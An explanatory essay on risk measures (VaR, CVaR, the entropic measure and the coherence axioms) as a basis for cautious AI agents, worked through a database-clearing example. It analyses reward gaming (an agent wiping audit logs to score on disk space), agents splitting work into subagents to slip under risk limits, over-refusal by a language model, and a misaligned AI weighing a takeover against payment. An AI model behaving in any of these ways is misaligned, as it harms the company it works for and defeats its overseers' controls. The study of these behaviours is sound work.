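# Coherent and Convex Risk Measures as a Basis for Cautious AI Decision-Making

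## What would it mean for an AI agent to be cautious?

A risk measure is a rule that assigns one number to an uncertain cost. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses, and engineers use them to choose plans for robots whose surroundings are not fully predictable. Coherent and convex risk measures are the ones that obey certain axioms, first proposed for bank capital in the late 1990s. Each is equivalent to a worst-case calculation over a range of probability distributions. Some AI safety researchers want AI agents to be cautious in roughly this way, and the axioms might give a principled reason for it.

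An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, often over many steps. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each next state and the cost of the step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Because the world is partly random, the same policy can produce a different total cost each time. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) calls this total a random cost, Z, where smaller values are better. A reward R is a cost with its sign reversed, Z = −R. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore minimises the expected value of Z, which is its probability-weighted average over all outcomes.

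### The average and the worst case

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out an old database. Deleting everything at once takes 1 unit of staff time in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, it destroys records that nobody can recover, a loss equivalent to 500 units. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.99. Making a backup first takes 8 units in 98 cases and 20 in the other two, when the backup fails and someone has to repeat it, so the expected loss is 8.24. An agent that minimizes expected loss therefore deletes everything at once. It would give the same score to a plan that lost exactly 5.99 every time, even though deleting at once is ruinous one time in a hundred. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) asks whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average.

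One reply is that the designers set the cost of losing the records too low at 500. With any figure above 725, the expected-cost agent would have made the backup. Majumdar and Pavone accept that reshaping costs can make an agent more sensitive to disasters, but warn that this quickly turns into "cost function hacking", which leads to irrational behaviour if the designer is careless. Still, expected-utility theory supports the reply, and it is a serious rival to everything that follows.

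Current language models behave much like the textbook agent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, a result classed as perfect risk neutrality. Most of the newest models tested computed the expected value and took the larger one, with Claude Opus 5 as the main exception. All the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the same models would treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe.

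The obvious repair is to judge every plan by its worst case, but this can stop the agent from acting at all. A third plan is to leave the database alone and accept the clutter, at a guaranteed cost of 15. Its worst case is 15, against 20 for the backup and 500 for immediate deletion, so the agent does nothing. It would still do nothing if the backup failed one time in a million, because a pure worst-case rule ignores probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that must never crash and so never leaves the garage. Wang and Chapman nevertheless credit the rule with great success in aerospace, and think it suitable where engineers can put firm bounds on the disturbances a system will meet and the resulting policy is not too cautious to be practical.

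Language models can also avoid a decision by refusing to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so many of the questions. On one question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. Such a large difference suggests that the model was reacting to the phrasing and doing little to assess the risk.

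### Looking at the bad end of the distribution

Between the average and the worst case lie rules that look at some share of the worst outcomes. The simplest uses a quantile, a cut-off point in a distribution: the 95% quantile of a cost is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below in at least 95% of cases. Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile with a financial name. For a chosen share q,

VaR_q(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ q.

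With q = 5%, immediate deletion has a VaR of 1, since its cost exceeds 1 only 1% of the time. The backup has a VaR of 8. An agent that minimises VaR therefore deletes at once, and would do so even if the lost records cost 500 billion. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At q = 30%, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99, so an agent that minimises VaR picks the second.

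Financial regulators met this problem in practice. The Basel Committee acknowledges in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) that its earlier rules, built on VaR, ignored losses with a probability below 1%. This gave banks an incentive to hold positions with little risk in normal conditions and a great deal in the tail. A capable agent that minimises VaR has the same incentive, and will tend to find plans whose disasters are just unlikely enough for the rule to ignore.

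Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, closes that gap by averaging over the worst share q of cases. Banks usually call it expected shortfall. To compute it by hand for immediate deletion at q = 5%, line up the hundred cases from worst to best and take the first five. Their costs are 500, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 504, and dividing by five gives 100.8. For the backup the five worst cases cost 20, 20, 8, 8 and 8, and the average is 12.8. When the cut falls in the middle of a block of equally costly outcomes, a formula in Wang and Chapman's survey does the same job:

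CVaR_q(Z) = VaR_q(Z) + (1/q) · E[max(Z − VaR_q(Z), 0)].

For immediate deletion this is 1 + (0.01 × 499)/0.05, again 100.8.

| Plan | Expected cost | VaR, q = 5% | CVaR, q = 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 5.99 | 1 | 100.8 | 500 |
| Back up, then delete | 8.24 | 8 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Leave it alone | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Only CVaR leads the agent to make the backup, which is probably what the company would have wanted, but this result depends on q, which somebody had to choose. At q = 100%, CVaR is just the expected cost, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. In this example, the agent deletes immediately for any q above roughly 68%, makes the backup for q between about 3.4% and 68%, and does nothing below that. The range for the backup is wide because the example's numbers happen to be favorable.

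### Four things to be cautious about

So far the agent has known the hundred cases and how likely each one is, like someone betting on fair dice. CVaR works well when the probabilities are known, but real agents rarely know them.

The figure of one in a hundred might come from the company's records of 200 earlier clean-ups, two of which went wrong. The true rate of disaster could then easily be 0.5% or 2%. Uncertainty about which probabilities are right is called ambiguity. It matters even to an agent that cares only about averages, because immediate deletion has a higher expected cost than the backup once the rate passes about 1.45%. Majumdar and Pavone note that experiments show people dislike ambiguity over and above ordinary risk. One common way to build that dislike into a machine is to write down a set of plausible probability distributions and judge each plan by its expected cost under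 whichever of them is worst for that plan.

The agent's model can also leave out possibilities. Say the payroll program still reads from the old database, and the agent does not know the program exists. None of the hundred cases includes unpaid staff, so no reweighting of them, however pessimistic, can account for that outcome. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the older name Knightian uncertainty for ignorance about regimes in which the agent has no learned model. They make the agent averse to novelty by having its prior beliefs allow a reward of −L, a very large loss, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and believes it could lose a lot. When its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, control passes to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising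 part of the agent never sets off a simple, computable type of event before a mentor has done so. The proof concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and the protection is only as good as the mentors.

Bank regulators reached a cruder version of the same idea. If a market variable has too few observed prices, the revised Basel rules exclude it from the expected-shortfall calculation and require the bank to hold capital against it based on a stress test, because the Basel Committee does not trust expected shortfall when data are sparse.

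Finally, the objective may itself be wrong. Designers give an agent a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. If the company scores the agent on disk space freed, wiping the audit logs scores well. The proxy records no harm from this in any scenario, so the expected loss, CVaR and worst-case loss are all low. A risk measure takes Z as its input and cannot detect that Z omits what matters. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent partly addresses this problem, but only because it treats novelty as a warning sign of both an unfamiliar world and an exploitable reward.

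Risk aversion could still help when an AI has the wrong objective, if it applied to something other than the proxy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, whatever their other goals turn out to be. A misaligned system of this kind would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover. At the level of risk aversion in the paper's running example, a 51% chance of about $394 is enough for the system to give up a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The argument does not hold if the system assigns a higher probability to a successful takeover than to being paid.

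*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trains language models towards a rule that values a gamble with winnings X at the sure sum the agent would find equally good, −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]. This is the entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)], with its sign reversed, where Z = −X and θ = α. At α = 0.01, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, so an agent following the rule prefers a sure $40 to the coin flip but prefers the coin flip to a sure $5. After training, however, one of the models was too cautious on every test item that checked whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

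An agent can be careful about one of these things and careless about another. Mikaelson and colleagues described two sets of rules for a model's own autonomy. One guaranteed it 34 independent decisions in every 100, and the other gave it an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Claude Opus 5, offered a guaranteed 14, turned the gamble down, saying in part that the riskier rules might contain errors. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models' stated reasons are a poor guide to what drives them. Taken at face value, though, Claude's objection was that the gamble might not be as described, and no adjustment for variance would have captured that.

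We judge every method below by how it handles known chance, ambiguity, missing possibilities and a wrong objective. The methods include the risk measures and three approaches that resemble them. The first is pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past data. The second is quantilization, where an agent picks at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution. The third is infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a more general kind of belief.

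### From bank capital to AI agents

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, issued its first capital requirements for market risk in January 1996, and VaR became the basis for banks that used their own models. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a sensible measure should have and showed that quantile-based rules such as VaR fail one of them. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, date the theory from that work and note its close ties to the theory of preferences under uncertainty. After the crisis of 2007–09, regulators added a second VaR for stressed markets, but they did not publish rules replacing both with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, until January 2016.

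Wang and Chapman trace machine learning's separate use of risk measures to 1994, when Heger introduced several, including one resembling VaR. Until the early 2000s, most work on autonomous systems used the entropic measure, partly because it takes little computation to optimise. They report that optimising it for a simulated stormwater system took 10 minutes, compared with 136 hours for CVaR. CVaR has since become more popular because it is easy to interpret and satisfies the coherence axioms.

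Majumdar and Pavone applied the axioms to robotics by imagining a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the cost of whatever the robot does. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. For immediate deletion of the database, a risk-neutral agency would require 5.99, one that used CVaR at 5% would require 100.8, and the most conservative would require 500. This is almost the same as the bank's situation, and it makes sense where money can repair the damage. More recent work, such as Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, asks more broadly what attitude to risk should guide an AI agent's decisions, and a deposit may not be relevant to that question.

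The axioms don't specify how cautious an agent should be. Majumdar and Pavone observe that the expected cost and the worst case both satisfy every axiom on their list. An agent that obeys them all could delete the database at once or never touch it. So the axioms may not justify caution at all, and may only describe one form it can take in an agent whose designers already wanted it.

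## What do the axioms require, and do they suit an AI agent?

Artzner and colleagues set four conditions on a risk measure ρ. Take any two costs Z and Z′, a fixed amount c, and a multiplier β that is not negative. The measure is coherent if it has these properties:

- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z).
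- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

If one plan's loss is never greater than another's, its risk is no greater either. Adding a certain loss to a plan raises its risk by exactly that amount, and multiplying a plan's loss by ten multiplies its risk by ten. The risk of two losses taken together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, kept monotonicity and translation invariance but replaced homogeneity and subadditivity with one weaker condition, convexity:

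ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z′), for any λ between 0 and 1.

A convex risk measure is one that is monotone, translation invariant and convex. Föllmer and Weber credit Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, and also Heath, with reaching the same idea independently. Every coherent measure is convex, because subadditivity bounds the risk of a blend by the sum of the risks of its two parts, and homogeneity factors the shares λ and 1 − λ out of those risks. The entropic measure is convex but not coherent.

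Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, object to the word "coherent" because it suggests that any other measure is inadequate. In their view, every set of axioms rests on a belief in those axioms, and no set is the best one. That seems right, and it means that each axiom needs its own defence. A defence that works for a bank may fail for an AI agent.

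### The capital that makes a plan acceptable

A supervisor can begin with a simpler judgement than a number, namely whether a position is acceptable. The acceptance set of a risk measure contains every cost whose risk is zero or less:

A = {Z : ρ(Z) ≤ 0}.

Anyone who has the set can recover the measure from it:

ρ(Z) = the smallest m for which Z − m is in A.

Here m is money that somebody pays in beforehand. The recovery works because translation invariance gives ρ(Z − m) = ρ(Z) − m, which is zero exactly when m = ρ(Z). For immediate deletion of the database, this m is the deposit of 100.8 under CVaR at q = 5%.

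Föllmer and Schied also work in the opposite direction, from a set of acceptable losses to a risk measure. Suppose a supervisor accepts a loss Z only if E[exp(θZ)] ≤ 1. The exponential makes large losses count far more than small ones. The smallest amount m that must be subtracted from Z to make it acceptable is (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], the entropic measure. An agent's designers may find this more natural than choosing a formula for ρ, since they can start from the plans they would approve.

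The axioms describe the shape of the set of acceptable costs. If ρ is monotone, any cost that is lower in every outcome than an acceptable one is also acceptable. If ρ is convex, any blend of two acceptable costs is acceptable. If ρ is positively homogeneous, every positive multiple of an acceptable cost is acceptable, however large.

### Monotonicity

Hardly anyone disputes monotonicity, yet a popular rule in robotics violates it. The rule scores a plan by its mean cost plus a multiple of its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. One costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller never costs more than the second and sometimes costs less. With a multiple of 1, the first controller scores 3.75 (mean 2.5, variance 1.25) and the second scores 3.4375 (mean 2.75, variance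 0.6875). A robot that minimizes this score therefore chooses the second controller because its costs vary less, even though the only difference is that it costs one unit more in the easiest case.

The robot still picks the dominated controller when the standard deviation replaces the variance, with scores of about 3.62 and 3.58. Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that a rule of this kind can rate one decision as worse than another even when the first has a lower loss with probability 1.

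Both rules go wrong because they penalise good surprises along with bad ones. Wang and Chapman describe an alternative, the upper semideviation, which counts only the amount by which a cost exceeds its mean. When this is added to the mean, the two controllers score 3 and 3.125, and the robot chooses correctly. It also chooses correctly with the entropic measure at θ = 2, but only narrowly, with scores of 3.379 and 3.386. For small risks the entropic measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, so engineers who like the variance rule can use it as a close substitute without the defect.

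A risk measure also cannot stop an agent scored on disk space freed from wiping the company's audit logs. Wiping them frees more space in every scenario so, by monotonicity, its measured risk is no higher than that of keeping them, whatever the value of q or θ.

One reply is to include in each outcome a hypothesis about what the company wants, and to define Z as the cost under that hypothesis. If some hypotheses make the logs valuable, wiping them no longer has the lower cost in every outcome, so monotonicity no longer determines the choice. This is an improvement, but somebody has to think of the hypotheses and give them probabilities, and a designer who had thought of the audit logs would probably have protected them anyway.

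### Translation invariance and the unit of cost

In finance, translation invariance means that adding cash to a position reduces the capital required by the same amount. If a bank must hold 100 against a position and adds 30 in cash, it needs to hold only 70 more. For an agent, the axiom means that a fixed loss common to all its plans does not affect its choice. If connecting to the database adds 2 units of loss to every plan, the agent can leave them out when comparing plans.

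Combined with monotonicity, the axiom also limits how much small errors in the cost estimate can affect the risk. If an agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε in every outcome, the true cost lies between the estimate minus ε and the estimate plus ε, so the true risk is within ε of the estimated risk. This guarantee is useful because agents often learn their cost estimates from data, but a learned estimate can be badly wrong in the rare outcomes that matter.

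The mean-plus-variance rule is translation invariant, because adding a constant c to a cost raises its mean by c and does not change its variance, so the score rises by exactly c. The rule is also convex, and it fails to be a convex risk measure only because it is not monotone. Majumdar and Pavone are therefore mistaken when they write, and repeat in their table of measures, that the rule satisfies law invariance and none of their other axioms.

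The axiom needs a common unit, since ρ(Z) + c makes sense only if risk and sure cost are on the same scale. Majumdar and Pavone make this their axiom zero, which requires all costs to be expressed in money. For a self-driving car, those costs include fuel, time, wear and crashes. They contrast this with the abstract penalties common in control engineering, such as the squared distance from a target path. Any common scale satisfies the formula, and writing a reward function already puts everything on one scale. But without money, ρ can no longer be interpreted as the amount to set aside to cover a loss. Nobody can deposit 100.8 units of reward to cover a deleted archive, and money may not be able to cover an injury either.

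Even within finance, academics and practitioners have criticised translation invariance on economic grounds, though they largely accept monotonicity and convexity, according to El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007) in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*. A supervisor collects the reserve today, but the loss arrives later, and if nobody knows the interest rate between the two dates, money today and money tomorrow are different units. El Karoui and Ravanelli therefore weaken the axiom to an inequality. In the notation used here, ρ(Z + c) ≤ ρ(Z) + c for positive c, so a sure future cost of 1 raises today's reserve by at most 1.

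For instance, suppose a unit of money next year is worth between 0.9 and 1 today, and a cautious supervisor always assumes whichever value is worse. A sure gain of 100 next year then has a risk of −90. Adding a sure cost of 100 in the same year cancels the gain and brings the risk to 0, so the risk rises by only 90. Many reinforcement learning agents discount later costs by a fixed factor, and the same effect would arise for an agent whose designers were unsure of the right factor.

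Transaction costs and limits on holdings are another problem for translation invariance. In *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets*, Arduca and Munari (2021) let the bank support its position with a portfolio of traded securities, and had to give up the axiom once they included these costs and limits. An agent with a hard budget faces a similar problem. If only 20 units of staff time remain, a certain loss of 15 does more than add 15 to the risk of every plan, because it can make a recoverable failure unrecoverable. Designers can still use the axiom if they include the consequences of an empty budget in Z, but they should not expect it to hold for staff time alone.

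### Ten times the stake

Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units. If costs are stated in cents instead of dollars, every figure is a hundred times larger, and the deposit should be too. This is hard to deny, but the formula ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) also covers a company that runs an operation at ten times the scale, which changes the actual costs and not just their units.

Föllmer and Schied objected to homogeneity because of liquidity, the ease with which a bank can sell what it holds. A bank can sell a small holding at the market price, but a very large sale pushes the price down, so the risk of a position may grow faster than its size. Föllmer and Weber make the same objection in terms of the acceptance set, since under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable no matter how much a bank scales it up.

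CVaR at q = 80% averages the worst 80 cases in 100. For a plan that loses 1 half the time and gains 2 the other half, those cases are fifty losses of 1 and thirty gains of 2, so the CVaR is (50 − 60)/80 = −0.125 and the plan is acceptable. At a thousand times the scale, the CVaR is −125, even though there is now an even chance of losing 1,000. An agent that minimises CVaR will therefore choose the largest stake available. The same holds for every coherent measure and every plan with a negative risk, so such an agent may be very selective about which risks it takes but has no reason to keep them small.

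The entropic measure gives a different answer. With θ = 0.1, the plan's risk is about −0.39 at the original scale and about 3.55 at ten times that scale. The agent likes the plan best at about 2.3 times the original scale and rejects it above about 4.8 times. The rule that Dhoot and colleagues trained language models towards behaves similarly. With their α of 0.01, an even chance of winning a prize is never worth more than about $69, however large the prize. People who worry about AI systems gambling for enormous gains should probably find this property more attractive than any of the coherence axioms.

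Defenders of homogeneity can answer that the extra harm should be included in the cost. If deleting ten databases at once would overwhelm the staff who restore them, the cost is more than 10Z, and a coherent measure applied to the correct cost will reflect this. This answer works when designers know how harm grows with scale. The entropic measure offers some protection when they don't, but its parameter θ has to be adjusted whenever the unit of cost changes. An agent with θ = 0.1 per hour of staff time needs θ = 0.1/60 per minute to make the same choices. Reinforcement learning systems often rescale their rewards during training, and an engineer who forgets to adjust θ will unknowingly change how cautious the agent is.

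Föllmer and Weber give another reason to go beyond coherence, which may matter more for agents. A bank can hold supporting capital in assets other than cash, and having more assets to choose from can only reduce the capital requirement. If the bank may hold only a limited amount of those assets, the resulting measure is convex but generally not coherent, even if the supervisor began with a coherent one. An agent's safeguards are usually limited too. If one human reviewer can check ten deletions a day, ten deletions may be safe but a hundred may not be, so the risk does not grow in proportion to the number of deletions.

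### Adding risks together

VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose two agents work independently, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. At q = 5%, each has a VaR of 0 because its chance of a loss is below the threshold. Together, they have a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of at least one loss, which is above the threshold, so their combined VaR is 100. A company with a VaR limit of zero would approve each agent separately but reject the pair.

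The CVaR of one agent is 80, since in the worst five cases out of a hundred it loses 100 four times and nothing once. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so the CVaR is (0.32 + 4.84)/0.05 = 103.2, well below the sum of the two separate CVaRs, 80 + 80 = 160.

Under VaR, a bank might reduce its capital requirement by splitting itself into smaller companies on paper. An AI agent that can start subagents might do something similar. If the limit applies to each subagent separately, the agent could divide a task into pieces that each fail slightly less often than the threshold, so that every piece passes. A subadditive measure removes this incentive, because the risk of the whole task cannot exceed the sum of the limits on the pieces.

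Majumdar and Pavone say the axiom captures the intuition that one robot can hedge against another's failure. Copies of one model don't provide this hedge if they share a blind spot, because they then fail on the same input. The table compares independent agents with copies that always fail together. Each agent again has a 4% chance of losing 100.

| Agents | VaR, q = 5% | CVaR, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
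| One agent | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent agents | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two copies that fail together | 0 | 160 |
| A hundred independent agents | 700 | about 853 |
| A hundred copies that fail together | 0 | 8,000 |

Subadditivity still holds in this case. It requires only that the combined risk not exceed the sum of the individual risks, and for the copies the two are equal, so CVaR correctly shows no benefit from diversification. VaR ranks the two groups the wrong way round, giving the hundred copies a risk of 0 and the hundred independent agents a risk of 700. But CVaR will also mislead if the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong. A company that assumes its hundred copies fail independently will compute a CVaR of 853 when the true figure is 8,000, and the axioms cannot be used to detect the error.

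Agents can also increase each other's costs. Two agents might edit the same file, or one compromised agent might use a password it shares with the rest. The joint cost is then greater than Z + Z′, and subadditivity only limits the risk of the sum. Designers then have to assess the system as a whole, because adding up the agents' individual risks would understate the danger.

#### Too much credit for diversification

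Dhaene and colleagues criticize subadditivity from a regulator's perspective. When two insurers merge, a subadditive measure allows the merged company to hold less capital than the two held before, which can leave policyholders less protected. The same can happen with the two agents if each now independently loses 100 with probability exactly 5%. Each has a CVaR of 100, so separate deposits of 100 cover every possible loss. Together they have a CVaR of 105, and a deposit of that size leaves 95 uncovered if both fail, which happens one time in 400. Pooling the deposits therefore raises the expected uncovered loss from zero to about 0.24.

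Is that a fault? The merged deposit is 95 smaller, and capital is expensive. Dhaene and colleagues make the trade-off explicit by choosing the deposit d that minimises

E[max(Z − d, 0)] + εd,

the expected uncovered loss plus a charge of ε for each unit of capital. They prove that the smallest best deposit is the VaR at q = ε. The total at that deposit is ε times the CVaR. For immediate deletion at ε = 5%, the best deposit is 1, and the total is 4.99 + 0.05 = 5.04, which is 5% of 100.8.

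So VaR and CVaR can play different roles in the same problem. VaR is the best amount to set aside when setting money aside is costly, and CVaR measures how bad the situation remains after that. Rockafellar presents the same relation as a practical method for minimising CVaR. An agent choosing between plans needs CVaR, so this theorem gives it no reason to minimise VaR. The argument for VaR is stronger where ρ(Z) is an actual reserve, such as the compute an operator keeps free in case an agent has to repeat its work. Dhaene and colleagues propose a condition for regulators in addition to subadditivity. Within a well-known class of coherent measures, they find that CVaR at a suitable level is the best capital requirement that satisfies this condition.

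#### Sensitivity to bad data

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) object that estimates of coherent measures can change greatly after small changes in the data. For example, two of the 200 clean-ups in the company's records cost 500 and the rest cost 1. If someone mistypes one of the 500s as 50,000, the CVaR rises from 100.8 to about 5,051, while the VaR stays at 1.

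Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is robust by the classical statistical definition, whereas convex measures that depend only on the distribution are not, because they are meant to respond to the tail. They describe a newer approach by Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle that replaces this yes-or-no classification with an index between 0 and 1, on which CVaR has the maximum value. For an agent, the insensitivity of VaR is hard to see as an advantage, because the 50,000, if it was not a typing error, was the most important record in the file. Still, the objection identifies a weakness, since an attacker able to insert a false disaster into the data of an agent that minimises CVaR could stop it from acting.

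Some coherent risk measures are also harder to learn than a mean. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule rewards a forecaster, on average, for reporting its true value, which makes it possible to estimate the quantity by ordinary regression. Quantiles are generally elicitable. Föllmer and Weber report that expectiles are the only elicitable coherent measures among those that depend only on the distribution. An expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to costs above it than to costs below it. CVaR is not elicitable by itself, so an agent cannot learn it with a single simple loss function as it could a mean. The agent can still learn CVaR, however, because Rockafellar's method estimates VaR and CVaR together.

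The best defence of CVaR on this front derives subadditivity instead of assuming it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2021) starts from four axioms, which are monotonicity, law invariance, a technical condition called prudence, and no reward for concentration. Under the last axiom, there is some stress event for which losses get no diversification discount if their worst cases all fall within it. Up to the choice of unit, the only measures that satisfy all four axioms are CVaR at different values of q. Someone who thinks coherent measures give too much credit for diversification can therefore still arrive at CVaR by starting from the cases that deserve no credit, which for AI agents are copies that fail together.

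### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone keep the four coherence axioms and add two. Comonotone additivity requires ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) when the costs Z and Z′ rise and fall together, meaning that no change of outcome raises one cost and lowers the other. Law invariance requires ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) whenever Z and Z′ have the same probability distribution, even if their bad outcomes happen in different circumstances. In their example, there are two equally likely situations. One task costs 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and another costs 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The owner should deposit the same amount for either task.

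The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels,

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_q(Z) ν(dq),

where the weights ν add up to 1. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this family, known as distortion risk measures, for robots. For instance, a designer could put half the weight on q = 100%, which is the expected cost, and half on q = 5%. Immediate deletion of the database then scores 53.4, the backup 10.5 and leaving the database alone 15. To choose the weights, they suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same setting.

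The table below extends theirs with a column for convexity and corrects the entry on mean plus variance.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex | Comonotone additive | Law invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
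| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The number of axioms a risk measure satisfies is a poor guide to its safety. VaR fails only subadditivity and the related property of convexity, yet it allowed a 20% chance of losing ten billion. The entropic measure fails three of the six axioms but would rule out that gamble.

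Majumdar and Pavone question whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot whose cost has two parts, one for leaning away from the vertical and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot separate balancing from looking, so it is unclear what adding the two risks would mean. They leave open whether designers should drop both axioms for such tasks or replace them.

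The same doubt applies to convexity, and to many agents besides humanoids. An agent can face a blend of two costs only if it can do part of one plan and part of the other. An investor can do this by putting half the money in each of two shares, but a program deciding whether to delete a file cannot. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans does not produce the blend either. If an agent could split its work evenly between two independent plans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100, its CVaR at q = 5% would fall from 80 to 51.6. If it tosses a coin and carries out one plan in full, it still has a 4% chance of losing 100, and its CVaR is still 80. Where the agent can divide its work, as when it spreads data over several servers, convexity has the same justification as in finance. Rockafellar gives engineers another reason to use a coherent measure, which is that if the cost is a convex function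 of the decision in each outcome, the measure keeps the whole problem convex and therefore easier to solve. That is a good reason to use one, but it is not evidence that the resulting behaviour is safe.

Law invariance can exclude some strange measures. Rockafellar points out that an agent could pick one scenario as its best guess and ignore the others, and that the resulting measure, ρ(Z) = the cost in that scenario, would be coherent. If the agent assumes that deletion will go normally, it assigns deletion a risk of 1 and deletes. Law invariance rules out this measure whenever another scenario is as likely as the chosen one, because the agent would then assign different risks to some costs with identical distributions.

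Law invariance, however, may be the hardest axiom to accept for an agent with unreliable probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone list it among the axioms that should arguably hold in any robotics application. Suppose an agent estimates a 1% chance of disaster from immediately deleting either of a company's two databases. The estimate for the first comes from 10,000 earlier deletions, while the estimate for the second is little more than a guess. The costs have the same distribution under the agent's reference distribution, so a law-invariant measure must assign both deletions the same risk. A coherent measure without the axiom could allow for disaster rates of up to 1.2% for the first database and 5% for the second, and assign them risks of about 7 and 26.

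## Why do the axioms amount to a worst case over probability distributions?

The risks of about 7 and 26 for the company's two databases are expected costs, each calculated at the highest disaster rate that the agent allows for. Every coherent risk measure works in this way. If the list of possible outcomes is finite, a risk measure ρ is coherent exactly when there is a closed convex set U of probability distributions for which

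ρ(Z) = the maximum of E_Q[Z] over all Q in U.

Here E_Q[Z] is the expected cost if the outcomes have the probabilities in Q. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it includes its own boundary. The set U is called the risk envelope. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, describe the worst distribution as an adversary's choice. The agent proposes a plan, and the adversary picks the distribution in the envelope that gives the plan the highest expected cost.

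Convex risk measures have a matching theorem:

ρ(Z) = the maximum of E_Q[Z] − c(Q) over all Q.

The adversary may now pick any distribution Q, but each choice incurs a penalty c(Q), which is larger for distributions that the agent takes less seriously. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a controller incurs a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 2.5. Its CVaR at q = 1/2 is the average of the two worst costs, 3.5. This is also the expected cost under a distribution that gives those two costs probability 1/2 each.

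The four coherence axioms do not mention probabilities. Föllmer and Weber stress that the general theory does not start from a probabilistic model, and that distributions enter only through these theorems, as stress tests. So a supervisor whose judgements obey the axioms has already committed to a set of distributions, even if they only sort plans into acceptable and unacceptable.

### Separating a bad plan from the acceptable ones

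One direction of the coherent theorem is easy to check, namely that ρ satisfies the axioms if it is the maximum expected cost over some set of distributions. If one plan never costs more than another, its expected cost is no higher under any distribution Q in the set. Adding c to a plan's cost adds c to every expected cost, because probabilities sum to 1, and multiplying the cost by ten multiplies every expected cost by ten. Subadditivity holds because the maximum for Z + Z′ uses a single Q for both plans, while assessing them separately allows a different Q for each.

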